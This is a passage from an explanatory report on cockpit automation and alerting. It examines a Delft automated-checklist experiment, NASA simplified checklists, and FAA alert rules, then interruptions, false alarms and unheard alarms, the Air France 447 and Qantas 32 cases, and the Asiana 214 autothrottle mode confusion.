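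When a failure occurs, the list appears, with a start button if the machine can run any of the steps. After the pilot presses the button, a progress bar shows the share of automated steps completed. The pilot can stop the sequence at any time. When the bar reads "Done", the pilot completes any remaining steps, and a green bar then shows that the checklist is complete. The short list can change along the way, because a sensed choice may remove one branch of the procedure and add steps from another.

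In one of the team's examples, three of the five steps run automatically and never appear on the short list. A pilot can open the whole checklist by pressing its name. During the failure, this is also the only way to see the deferred steps, such as a change to the later approach checklist.

This combines the two forms of permission described earlier. The pilot consents to the whole list by pressing the button, and each switch movement after that is an unrequested action under management by exception. The pilot would find it difficult to object in time. The designers allowed half a second for each switch, so the three hidden steps would take about a second and a half, and the progress bar shows how many steps are complete but not which ones.

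### Twelve pilots and two failures

The Delft team tested the design against a copy of the Boeing 787's electronic checklist. *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management*, Reitsma's doctoral dissertation (2025), describes the same experiment and adds some details. Fourteen current or recently retired airline pilots took part, all qualified on the Boeing 737, and each used only one of the two checklists. The researchers excluded one pilot from each group, one for not following the instructions and the other because of incomplete data, which left six per group.

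The simulator combined the systems of a 737 with the alerts of a 787, on touchscreens. Each pilot sat alone as pilot monitoring and did not have to fly. During a flight from Kazakhstan to Russia, each dealt with two failures, in an order that varied:

- In the electrical failure, the drive shaft of one generator broke. The automatic changeover to the other generator also failed, so part of the aircraft lost power. Twelve checklists appeared within a few seconds.
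- In the hydraulic failure, a leak drained one of three hydraulic systems. Pilots train for this more often, and it called for only one substantial checklist.

The pilots had to complete the checklists and decide where to land while answering radio calls addressed to their flight. The researchers told the group with the automated checklist to complete it only through the automation, but these pilots could read the full checklist before or after doing so.

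| Median result | Electrical, standard list | Electrical, automated list | Hydraulic, standard list | Hydraulic, automated list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on checklists | 728.8 s | 500.7 s | 322.1 s | 187.0 s |
| Time until all lists were complete | 832.8 s | 602.2 s | 348.5 s | 240.4 s |
| Time to choose an airport | 474.7 s | 233.2 s | 328.6 s | 157.7 s |
| Mental effort, from 0 to 150 | 37.5 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 |
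| Self-rated situation awareness | 18.5 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 16.5 |

The automated list reduced the time spent on checklists by 31 percent in the electrical failure and 42 percent in the hydraulic one, and roughly halved the time to choose an airport. Linskens and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant. The total time to complete all lists also fell by about 30 percent, but this difference was not statistically significant. Neither mental effort nor self-rated awareness differed significantly between the groups.

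The significant results are less secure than they look because the reported p-values, between 0.033 and 0.046, match a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would roughly double them, putting them all above the usual 0.05 threshold. The team had predicted faster checklists, so a one-sided test is defensible for checklist times. But the evidence that the list saves time comes as much from the size of the differences, and their presence in both failures, as from the test.

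The automated list saved time partly by operating switches faster and partly by letting pilots work on several checklists at once. When a list told pilots to wait two minutes, those with the automated list usually started another in the meantime, because the machine would finish the first one. Pilots with the standard list mostly completed one at a time. Working on several lists also gives pilots more unfinished tasks to keep in mind. This may partly explain why the median effort rating in the electrical failure was higher with automation, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

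In the dissertation, Reitsma considers his earlier estimate of 39 percent a reliable predictor of the time saved. The figures are close, but they measure different things. His 39 percent includes timers and choices that sensors can settle, which the 787's electronic checklist already handled for the comparison group. The actions left to automate make up only about 25 percent of the handbook. The earlier paper also warned that removing items does not save a proportional amount of time, because reading a long note takes longer than moving a switch. Since the comparison covers only two of more than a hundred failures, the agreement may be a coincidence.

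### Whether automation did any harm

Reitsma concludes from the experiment that automating these tasks can significantly reduce workload without harming situation awareness, but the pilots' workload ratings showed no significant reduction in either failure. The researchers argue that total workload may still have been lower because pilots experienced the same workload for a shorter time. That is possible, but the pilots gave one overall rating after each failure, and it's unclear whether they considered how long the failure lasted.

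The claim about awareness is based on the lack of a significant difference, which is weak evidence with groups this small. Pairing each of the six pilots in one group with each of the six in the other gives 36 pairs. For a significant result, even in the one-sided test, one group must score higher in at least 29. On awareness, the pilots with the standard list scored higher in about 23 pairs in each failure, and the medians were 3.5 and 4.5 points lower with the automated list. These results are compatible with no effect, but also with a loss of awareness that would matter to an airline.

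The groups also differed in experience. Pilots with the standard list averaged 10,150 flight hours and 44 years of age, and four of the six were captains. Those with the automated list averaged 6,800 hours and 35 years, and two were captains. Reitsma attributes the imbalance to late enrolment and considers the groups comparable enough for an exploratory study. But experienced pilots may rate their awareness higher whichever list they use, which would make the automated list look worse than it is. They may also work through failures faster, in which case the experiment understates the time saved.

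Self-ratings are a weak test of awareness because people can't report what they failed to notice. The pilots' comments are more informative. All the pilots who used the automated list wanted more feedback about what it had done, though most were reasonably confident in it. The designers had deliberately kept information to a minimum, expecting pilots to infer from the context which switches had moved. Some pilots evidently preferred not to rely on inference and spent time checking the panels themselves.

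The researchers also point to the pilots' choice of airport, which was similar in both groups. After the hydraulic failure, four of six pilots in each group continued to the planned destination, which was the better choice. After the electrical failure, five of six pilots with the standard checklist and four of six with the automated one diverted to the nearest airport. But that airport offered only an approach that relies on the aircraft's own navigation equipment, and some airlines do not permit that approach after such a failure. None of the twelve pilots considered whether they were still allowed to fly it, and many did not fully understand the electrical fault.

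The similar decisions therefore do not show that the two groups understood the situation equally well. Neither group asked whether they could legally land at the airport they chose, so the test could hardly have revealed any further loss of understanding. The faster decisions are also less encouraging, because pilots with the automated list chose an airport in half the time but none of them used the time they saved to ask that question. Reitsma likewise says that automating the switches has to go together with better support for planning, and the second half of his dissertation develops displays for that purpose.

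A more basic limitation is that the automation never made a mistake. The researchers did not compare accuracy, because either list counts as complete only when all its steps are, and because pilots may deliberately override a step. The study therefore excludes the error that concerned Mosier and colleagues, in which the checklist and the aircraft disagree. *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents*, by Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, describes a real disagreement of this kind. In 2008, two frozen sensors on an Airbus A320 outvoted the one that still worked, and the aircraft stalled and crashed off the French coast. A checklist that acts on sensor data could smoothly carry out the wrong steps if the data were wrong.

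The pilots had no flying to do, and each used the list for only a few hours. Linskens and colleagues did not study complacency, and Reitsma notes that it often takes a long time to develop. Based on this experiment, airline pilots who are new to an automated list and have nothing to fly can probably complete it faster when it works, but it is still unclear whether they would notice if it failed.

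### Shorter lists with the pilot still at the switches

*Impact of Advanced Synoptics and Simplified Checklists during Aircraft Systems Failures*, by Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, describes how NASA researchers tried to save time while still having pilots carry out every action. They moved information about which equipment had failed from the checklists to a diagram of the aircraft's systems. The diagram also gave figures such as landing distance, which pilots otherwise look up in tables. These changes shortened the checklist for a hydraulic failure by a quarter and the one for unreliable airspeed by half.

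Twelve crews from three airlines, all current on the 737-800, each handled two failures in a full-motion simulator, one with the standard checklist and the other with the simplified one.

| Median time to complete the list | Standard list | Simplified list with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic failure | 8.0 min | 4.7 min |
| Unreliable airspeed | 6.6 min | 2.5 min |

The savings are about 41 and 62 percent, at least as large as those from the Delft list. As at Delft, workload ratings did not differ. Crews with the diagram also showed signs of making better decisions. When a blocked sensor made one airspeed indicator read too high, five of six crews with the diagram declared an emergency, compared with two of six without it. The sixth crew with the diagram responded to the false overspeed warning by descending before looking at either the diagram or the checklist, and ended up actually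 flying too fast.

The order of the flights probably exaggerates the benefit. Every crew flew with the standard list first and the simplified one second, after an earlier normal flight with the new displays. By the last flight, they had more practice with the simulator and had just handled another failure. In a later NASA experiment, which the same team's paper on loss of control summarises, the average time fell by less, from 12 minutes 25 seconds to 9 minutes 21 seconds (25 percent) for unreliable airspeed and from 12 minutes 54 seconds to 8 minutes 57 seconds (about 30 percent) for a hydraulic failure. These savings are close to the Delft team's savings in total time.

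The Delft list moves the switches itself, but it also gives the pilot less to read. The experiment did not separate these two changes, so either could explain the Delft list's advantage over the 787's list. A third group, with a shortened list but moving the switches themselves, would have shown how much the automation contributes. If it contributes little, designers could get most of the speed from a shorter list and leave the switches to the pilots.

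Diagrams also help the pilot flying, who often has too much to do to follow every note the other pilot reads aloud, because the information stays available for the rest of the flight. On aircraft that already have such diagrams, using them is optional. But Etherington and colleagues point out that once a diagram replaces part of a checklist, it becomes essential equipment, which could raise the cost of certifying it.

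### What to show at each step, and what it costs

If the machine moves the switches, pilots need another way to learn some of what they learned by moving them. In a 2011 study, Thomas varied how much of the work the automation did, from none to all, and how many computer-generated voice messages announced its progress. The tasks were steps that crews normally do from memory at the start of a failure. Pilots tended to report lower workload when the automation did more, though Linskens and colleagues note that the scenario was too easy for the difference to mean much in practice.

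When Thomas let the pilots design the automation, almost all wanted it to perform the tasks, and they wanted to keep the voice messages for at least some of those tasks. They were evenly split over whether it should ask permission first. The Delft pilots also asked for feedback. Pilots in both studies seemed willing to let the automation operate the switches, but they still wanted to know the switches' positions.

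A design that met this request could supply the information in three places. Before the start, it would show which switches it is about to move and why. During the sequence, it would name each step as it happens, with the switch's new position and, where possible, a separate sign that the system has responded, such as a change in pressure. If the two disagreed, it would stop. Afterwards, it would leave a record of what had changed and what the crew can no longer do. For the overheated air supply, the display might read:

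- Wing anti-ice off.
- Air supply reset, warning light still on.
- Left pack off, right pack now on high flow.
- Avoid icing conditions.

Reitsma and colleagues add that the position of every switch on the panel must match what the automation has done. Otherwise, a pilot who looks up to check would be misled.

All this takes time, as the Delft team acknowledges, but a rough calculation suggests that most of the time saved by automation would remain. Adults read about 175 to 300 words per minute, so a ten-word step takes 2 to 3.4 seconds to read. The Delft list allows half a second per step, and slowing it to reading speed would add 1.5 to 2.9 seconds to each. Automation removes an estimated average of 2.5 items per checklist, so the twelve lists in the electrical failure would contain about 30 automated steps. Showing them all long enough to read would add 45 to 87 seconds, compared with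 the 228 seconds the automated list saved in that failure.

Feedback may also save some time, because pilots who can see the result of each step have less reason to search the panels for it. Asking for approval at every step would take longer, because the pilot would have to read the line, judge it and press a button 30 times, and might soon be pressing without reading. A designer could have the list pause only at steps that limit the rest of the flight, such as one that removes anti-ice protection, and run through the others at reading speed.

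## What alerts cost in attention

A pilot can choose when to read what an automated checklist has done, but has less choice with an alert, which is designed to interrupt whatever the pilot is doing. If every unrequested action raised an alert, the crew of an ordinary A320 flight would get several before reaching cruise, nearly all for events that required no action from them. Without alerts, the crew would have to notice these actions by glancing at an annunciator that pilots often fail to check.

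### Three levels of urgency

The US certification rule for alerts on airliners, 14 CFR 25.1322, ranks them by how soon the crew must know about a condition and how soon they must respond. FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) gives the text that took effect in January 2011.

| Level | Awareness | Response | Colour | Attention-getting cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate | Immediate | Red | At least two senses |
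| Caution | Immediate | Later | Amber or yellow | At least two senses |
| Advisory | Needed, but not at once | Possibly later | Any except red or green | None required |

The two senses can be any pair of sight, hearing and touch. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), which describes one accepted way to meet the rule, adds that some warnings are too urgent for a general light and chime. A ground-proximity warning, for example, should have its own voice message or tone and its own visual signal in front of each pilot.

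Cautions and warnings typically use the same kinds of light and sound, so a caution interrupts a pilot about as strongly as a warning does. Unlike a warning, though, a caution can wait until the pilot finishes a radio call. An advisory normally engages one sense, and the designer should place it where the crew looks from time to time. It takes little attention, but a busy crew may not see it for a while.

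### Returning to an interrupted task

Interruptions can cause pilots to make mistakes in the task they were already doing. Latorella (1999), in *Investigating Interruptions*, measured this with 14 airline pilots at NASA's Langley Research Center. Each pilot flew descents and approaches alone in a simulator similar to a Boeing 737, working through set procedures such as tuning radios and noting faulty equipment. Air traffic control interrupted some of these procedures with instructions, such as to enter a new runway in the flight management computer.

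In Latorella's study, pilots made 53 percent more errors in interrupted procedures than in uninterrupted ones, averaging about one error in every two interrupted procedures and one in every three uninterrupted ones. They also made about one error for every six interrupting tasks. An interrupted procedure, including the interrupting task, took about 1.6 seconds less than the two done separately, although this difference was only marginally significant. Measuring time alone would therefore have shown no harm. Latorella suggests that the pilots may have hurried to make up for the interruption and so made more mistakes.

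The number of errors depended on whether the pilots were listening or reading. In *Effects of Modality on Interrupted Flight Deck Performance* (Latorella, 1998), an instruction arrived while the pilots were either listening to a 45-second recording of airport conditions or reading a status page. It came as either a voice message or text on a screen, with a brief sound to announce the text.

| Task and interruption | Errors in the procedure | Errors in the interrupting task | Delay before starting the interrupting task |
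|---|---|---|---|
| Listening, voice message | 0.96 | 0.14 | 12.0 s |
| Listening, text message | 0.29 | 0.25 | 23.7 s |
| Reading, voice message | 0.39 | 0.43 | 10.2 s |
| Reading, text message | 0.21 | 0.11 | 11.0 s |

The figures are averages per trial, and the delays are measured from when the pilot acknowledged the message. A voice message that arrived while the pilot was listening to the recording led to more than twice as many procedural errors as any other combination, probably because neither the message nor the recording left anything on a screen to return to. Pilots could leave a text message on the screen until they had finished listening, which explains both the long delay and the lower number of procedural errors.

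Any design that announces automated actions by voice could interrupt a pilot who is already listening. An automated checklist that spoke each step during a clearance, for example, would recreate the worst combination in the table. A written record on the display would let the pilot finish listening first, but the pilot might then respond late.

The error rates are probably higher than they would be in airline flying, because the pilots had no second crew member to help them keep their place, the procedures put tasks in an unfamiliar order, and interruptions were unusually frequent. Each interruption also brought a new task, whereas an alert about a routine mode change requires only a look. But the pilots were experienced and the interruptions were simple and familiar, so experience does not seem to stop interruptions from causing errors.

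### Why most alerts for rare events are false

An interruption is easier to justify if it reports something real. An alerting system is right when it sounds an alert for a real event (a hit) or stays silent when there is no event (a correct rejection). It is wrong when it stays silent during an event (a miss) or sounds an alert without one (a false alarm).

Suppose an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on a given flight. The system detects 99 percent of events and sounds falsely on 1 percent of flights without one. Over 100,000 flights, the results would be:

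| | Event happens | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 hits | 999 false alarms |
| No alert | 1 miss | 98,901 correct rejections |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are true, or about 9 percent. With p for the chance of the event, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

`share of alerts that are true = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)`

The system has a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate, but only one flight in 1,000 has the event, so most alerts are false. A pilot who flies 500 times a year would get about five false alerts a year and a true one about every two years.

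Increasing the hit rate to 100 percent would hardly help, since the share of true alerts would still be about 9 percent. A designer can instead require stronger evidence before the alert sounds. If the sensor's readings follow bell curves with and without the event, as is usually assumed, this could cut the same detector's false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent while lowering its hit rate to about 94 percent. Over the 100,000 flights, it would sound 194 times instead of 1,098, and nearly half the alerts would be true, but it would miss six events instead of one. Whether that is acceptable depends on the event. Few designers would accept five more missed engine fires in exchange for fewer false alerts.

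The FAA distinguishes false alerts from nuisance alerts, which come from a system working as designed but are inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances. Nuisance alerts are the main danger in announcing actions the pilots did not request. For example, a chime at every altitude capture would be accurate but almost never useful.

### What people do with an unreliable alert

Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is leaving the system unchecked while it is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance. A pilot whose system often gives false alarms but never misses an event has reason to doubt its alerts but can trust its silence. If the system misses many events but never gives a false alarm, the pilot should act on every alert but keep checking in between.

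Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people separate the two in this way. Thirty-two undergraduates used a joystick to keep a drifting target under control while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the reading left its permitted range and the student had to press a key. A quarter of the students had no aid. Each of the others had a voice alert that was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses, and knew in advance which kind of error, if any, to expect.

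| Aid | Real failures announced | False alarms | Detection score (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 2.04 |

The score d′ measures how well a person tells failures from normal readings, regardless of how readily they press the key. Students whose aid gave false alarms scored worst. They also steered less accurately in the seconds before any alert, with an average error of 243, compared with 182 for the group whose aid missed failures and between 98 and 131 for the other two groups. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so these students could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid sounded. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, while misses appeared to reduce only reliance.

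Alternatively, the students whose aid gave false alarms may have steered worse because they were preparing for the next alert, rather than because they doubted the aid's silence. The aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so they knew that an alert was almost certainly coming and that they would have to check it. Looking at the gauge beforehand would have made that check easier. In either case, the false alarms took attention from steering, but on an aircraft with far fewer alerts the pilot would have less to prepare for.

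The experiment gives only limited support to the "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore true alerts or respond late after many false ones. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms still acted on 93 percent of true alerts, compared with 96 percent for students with a perfect aid. The first group also rejected about two-thirds of the false alarms. Many evidently checked the gauge before deciding, which they could do because it was in front of them.

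Evidence from trained people is mixed. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues), pilots flew a simulated drone while an aid that was right 60 percent of the time monitored the drone's systems. According to Dixon and colleagues' later summary, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes to the system gauges and away from their other tasks. The FAA warns in its guidance that frequent false or nuisance alerts may lead a crew to ignore a real one, but it presents this as a design principle and gives no data on how often it happens.

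The best-known evidence against a cry-wolf effect among professionals comes from air traffic control. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied 495 alerts warning US controllers that two aircraft might come too close. About 45 percent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that the additional unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded later. Controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the alert sounded.

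An air traffic controller watches traffic continuously and can judge an alert at a glance. Pilots can judge a warning about speed or altitude in a similar way, but not a fire warning from a cargo hold they cannot see. The cry-wolf effect may therefore be weakest where the crew can quickly check the alert. Checking still takes time, so false alarms can be a burden even if crews never ignore a true one.

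### Alarms that pilots do not hear

Pilots can also fail to respond to an alarm because of inattentional deafness, which is the failure to notice a clearly audible sound while attention is on something else. Frédéric Dehais and his colleagues tested 28 general aviation pilots for it in a simulated cockpit. In their paper on the study, *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, they argue that aviation specialists usually attribute an unanswered alarm to other causes, such as poor hearing, deliberate risk-taking or a decision to ignore it.

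In a later study, pilots flew a simulated aerobatic aircraft while lying in a brain scanner and had to report alarms that sounded at regular intervals. *Why pilots don't always hear alarms*, the research team's account in The Conversation, reports that the pilots missed about 35 percent of the alarms, even though they knew to expect them. When the flying became critical, areas at the front of the brain became active and, according to the team, effectively switched off the region that processes sound.

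The scan links missed alarms with brain activity but does not show that one caused the other. A scanner is also noisy and unlike a cockpit, and a pilot might hear an alarm during a difficult manoeuvre but fail to report it. Other experiments have therefore recorded electrical activity from the scalp in more realistic settings. *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms* tested 13 pilots in a moving simulator under low and high workload. *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness* recorded pilots during real flights and linked missed alarms to disrupted timing in brain activity. This makes it harder to attribute all the misses to the scanner or to pilots not reporting alarms they heard.

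The detection rate in the scanner is a poor guide to how often airline crews miss alarms. The pilots had to report repeated sounds that required no other action, whereas a cockpit warning comes with a light, a message and often a change in the aircraft's behaviour. The experiments do show that a healthy, willing pilot can miss an audible alarm. Pilots are most likely to miss one when they are busiest, which is also when some of the most important alarms sound.

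### The stall warning on Air France 447

The dispute over unheard alarms is sharpest for Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots never mentioned it or the stall.

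AIN's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012) reports that the stall warning sounded more than 70 times while the aircraft fell at up to 11,000 feet per minute. The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, considered several explanations for why the pilots did not respond. Sébastien David, who led the human-factors group, suggested that they were so stressed and so absorbed in what they were seeing that their brains did not process the sound. Alternatively, they may have heard it but believed the aircraft was flying too fast. Buffeting, the noise of the air and a cue on the main flight display could all have seemed to support that belief.

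The voice recording can't establish whether the pilots failed to hear the warning or heard it and dismissed it as false, because pilots who dismissed it might not have mentioned it either. Deafness is somewhat less likely to be the whole explanation because each pilot on Flight 447 had almost a minute to notice a continuous warning, while the experiments used short, separate alarms. But no experiment has put a crew under comparable stress.

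The warning's logic may have added to the confusion. The A330's stall warning does not sound when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots, and Aviation Safety notes that it was below that for much of the descent. The warning could therefore stop while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. If a pilot then lowered the nose, which is the correct response, the airspeed could rise above 60 knots and set the warning off again. A crew who took silence to mean that the danger had passed would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

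Certification rules require an alert to disappear once its condition no longer exists, which encourages pilots to take silence as a sign that the problem has ended. The BEA recommended reviewing how stall warnings work at very low measured speeds and adding a dedicated visual stall warning. The visual warning would help pilots who did not hear the alarm, but it might do less for a crew who heard it and did not believe it. That crew would need evidence that the wing was stalled, such as its angle to the air, which the A330 did not display directly.

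### Too many alerts at once

Correct alerts can also overwhelm a crew. On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. The debris caused a multitude of system failures, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013). A World Socialist Web Site article (2010) on the bureau's preliminary report put the number of error messages at 54. Counts like this press figure depend on whether they include messages that appeared later or repeated.

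According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the official report, the crew flew a holding pattern while they worked through the procedures for the messages on the aircraft's central alerting display. The initial procedures took 50-odd minutes, or roughly a minute for each of the 54 messages. The five pilots had enough fuel and altitude to take that time. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the damage and the leaks, which the messages could not fully describe.

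Most of the messages had the same cause. A broken engine can cut a hydraulic line, and the loss of pressure then affects the brakes and flight controls, each with its own message and procedure. Each message may be accurate, but the crew still has to work out that they all stem from one event. The electrical failure in the Delft experiment, with its twelve checklists, posed the same problem on a smaller scale.

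### Ranking, delaying and grading alerts

Alerting systems handle large numbers of alerts mainly by ranking them by urgency. The FAA's guidance puts time-critical warnings first, then other warnings, cautions and advisories. Only one sound should normally play at a time, though a more urgent one can interrupt it if the delay would matter. Within each level, the crew must be able to tell which alert is the most recent or the most urgent. Ranking helps the crew decide where to start, but it does not reduce the number of alerts. The A380's display ranked its messages, and the crew still had to go through them.

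A system can also hold back, or inhibit, an alert. The guidance recommends this if the alert would be unnecessary, if it could cause a hazard by distracting the crew or prompting them to act, or if a single higher-level alert could replace several with the same cause. Airbus aircraft, for example, hold back many cautions during the fast part of the take-off roll, because a pilot who tried to stop for a minor fault could run off the end of the runway. On Flight 32, combining alerts might have helped the crew see the common cause. But software can combine alerts only if its designers foresaw them occurring together, and debris may cut through systems that have no other connection.

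Latorella's results give some support for protecting the last part of an approach from interruptions. Pilots took about 1.3 seconds longer to start the interrupting task when interruptions came just before the final approach than when they came at around 18,000 feet, and they made 51 percent more flight-path inputs per second before resuming the procedure. But her experiment did not compare delayed alerts with immediate ones. The FAA says its guidance comes from certification experience, and it asks manufacturers to show that delaying or inhibiting an alert does not reduce safety on their own aircraft.

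Likelihood alerts, which tell the pilot how probable the event is, address the base-rate problem more directly. Suppose the detector in the earlier example used both thresholds. Over 100,000 flights, it would give:

| Alert | Number | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | 194 | 94 | 49% |
| "Possible" | 904 | 5 | 0.5% |

A crew could respond at once to the first kind and check the second when they had time. The system would still announce 99 of the 100 events, but more than four-fifths of the alerts would no longer need to interrupt anyone. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms like these in 1988 in a laboratory task that combined tracking with monitoring. They found that the alarms could help people divide their attention and did not necessarily add to their load. The remaining danger is that a pilot might dismiss the five true events in the second row after hundreds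 of false alerts.

When pilots don't hear an alarm, designers can add a signal for a second sense, as the current rule already requires for warnings and cautions, or change the sound. *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026) tested harsh, rapidly fluctuating sounds under high mental workload and found that they helped. The task only resembled flying, so it is still unclear whether the benefit would last in a cockpit where crews heard the sound often. Harsher sounds may also make false alarms more stressful. One traditional explanation for unanswered alarms, listed in *The cognitive factors of auditory alarms deafness*, is that pilots silence an unpleasant noise without thinking about its meaning.

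US law now requires part of this approach. After the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act allowed a two-year grace period, then barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner type unless its alerting system distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew prioritise their actions and respond to failures. The 737 family lacks a central system of this kind, and the FAA had not yet certified two MAX versions, the 737-7 and 737-10, when the grace period ended in December 2022.

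Congress then exempted aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification before the 2020 Act became law. In return, it required the MAX fleet to have another source of data on the wing's angle to the air and a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings, on a timetable tied to certification of the 737-10. The general requirement still applies to later designs, but it doesn't limit how many alerts may appear at once. An aircraft could comply and still give its crew a flood of alerts like the one on Flight 32.

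### Alert or status line

Under FAA guidance, conditions the crew do not need to know about should not raise an alert. An automated action therefore does not justify an alert by itself. When an A320's engine generators take over from the auxiliary engine during start-up, the crew do not need to do anything. When a generator fails in flight and another source takes over its load, the automation also switches circuits, but the crew should be alerted because the aircraft has lost a backup, even though the lights have stayed on.

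The cost of an alert can be part of the same test. Let q be the chance that the crew need to respond and would not otherwise notice in time, L the harm if they do not, and c the cost of the interruption. An alert is worthwhile if:

`qL > c`

For an altitude capture, q is very small because the crew usually expect it and the altitude is usually right, so an unobtrusive word on the annunciator is the better choice. When the autopilot disconnects, a pilot must take over at once, and both q and L are large unless a pilot disconnected it deliberately. c also varies, which is the argument for holding some alerts back during take-off and landing.

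An unexpected mode change is harder to classify. If the autopilot drops from one mode into another as designed, nothing has failed, so the change may not count as a non-normal condition that requires an alert under the rule. The pilot may then get only a new word and a box that lasts ten seconds. But these changes are much rarer than altitude captures, and the 747 pilots often missed automatic mode changes. A brief sound or vibration for these changes alone would rarely interrupt crews, and when it did, there would be a good chance they had missed the change.

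## Working out what happened and stepping in

A sound or a vibration can tell a pilot that the automation has done something unexpected. The pilot then has to identify the change, judge whether it suits the flight, decide whether to override it, and act. These steps have to fit into the time the aircraft leaves:

`time to notice + time to identify and judge + time to act < time available`

An alert shortens only the time a pilot takes to notice a mode change. Working out why the mode changed can take a long time, because the flight mode annunciator shows the new mode but not the reason for it.

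### Mode changes that follow from something else

In 1997, Sarter, Woods and Billings described what they called automation surprises, in which the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something the crew counted on. These surprises occur when what the pilots think they have set up differs from what the automation is set up to do. Researchers use the term mode confusion when pilots believe the automation is in one mode but it is in another.

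This gap can result from a wrong entry or from an indirect mode change, in which the automation changes mode because of an input the pilot made for another purpose, a condition its sensors detected, or a rule in its own logic. For example, if an A320 pilot selects a new altitude while the aircraft is levelling off at the old one, the vertical mode reverts to vertical speed, even though the pilot meant only to change the altitude. The aircraft then keeps climbing or descending at about the rate it had when the mode changed.

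Researchers have known about such surprises for decades. Barshi, a psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, cites work on them from 1989 to 2024 and writes that people still struggle with the supervisory role.

### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, in good weather. Three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot flying had unintentionally switched off the automatic speed control, according to *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

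He was an experienced captain training on the 777. The pilot monitoring was also a captain, on his first flight as an instructor, and a relief first officer watched from a third seat. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was about 400 feet too high. Albright, in *Case Study*, reprints the investigators' account of what followed:

1. The pilot flying had set the selected altitude to 3,000 feet, ready for a go-around (an abandoned landing). The aircraft was already well below that.
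2. Wanting to descend faster, he selected a mode called flight level change. It uses pitch to control speed and engine power to reach the selected altitude. Since that altitude was now above the aircraft, the thrust levers moved forward for a climb.
3. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle. The autothrottle changed to HOLD, a mode in which it neither moves the levers nor controls speed.
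4. He lowered the nose and continued the approach by hand.

Pulling the levers back was a sensible response to an unwanted climb, but it also disabled the speed control. The annunciator changed from THR to HOLD, with a green box around the new word for ten seconds. HOLD stayed on the display for more than a minute, and none of the three pilots noticed it.

The crew also came close to restoring the speed control by accident. Each pilot had a switch for the flight director, which draws guidance cues on the main display. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of turning both switches off on a visual approach, then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. This time, the instructor turned off only the other pilot's switch. According to the full report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), having both off at once would have returned the autothrottle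 to its speed mode, and it would have held the approach speed of 137 knots.

The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed while it was on, and would resume doing so when he let go of the levers. He also expected it to add power at a minimum speed, much as alpha floor does on the A320, which he had flown as a captain. The 777 has a similar feature, which engages the autothrottle when the speed has been too low for one second (Cox, 2014, *Automation exceptions and flight path management*). The threshold was 124 knots at that flap setting, but the feature does not work in HOLD. Even if the pilot had seen the word "HOLD", he might have thought it meant that the autothrottle was holding his speed.

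Cox, who investigated the accident for the NTSB, found that many other 777 pilots did not know about the exception. When investigators described a similar sequence to Asiana instructors, one predicted that the levers would advance again, another did not know, and two gave the right answer. In 2010, an FAA test pilot with 500 hours on the 777 had been alarmed when the similar system on a Boeing 787 let the speed fall. These pilots were not a random sample, so these cases can't show how common the misunderstanding was, but they make it hard to blame the accident on one pilot's poor understanding of his aircraft.

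### Where the time went

The table follows the last part of the approach, using the investigators' timeline.

| Time before impact | Height | Airspeed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 s | About 1,400 ft | About 167 knots | Autothrottle enters HOLD |
| 35 s | 500 ft | 137 knots | Speed reaches its target, engines still at idle |
| 18 s | 200 ft | About 120 knots | Pilot monitoring notices the low speed |
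| 11 s | 124 ft | 114 knots | Caution chime sounds |
| 7 s | About 90 ft | About 109 knots | Pilot monitoring advances the thrust levers |

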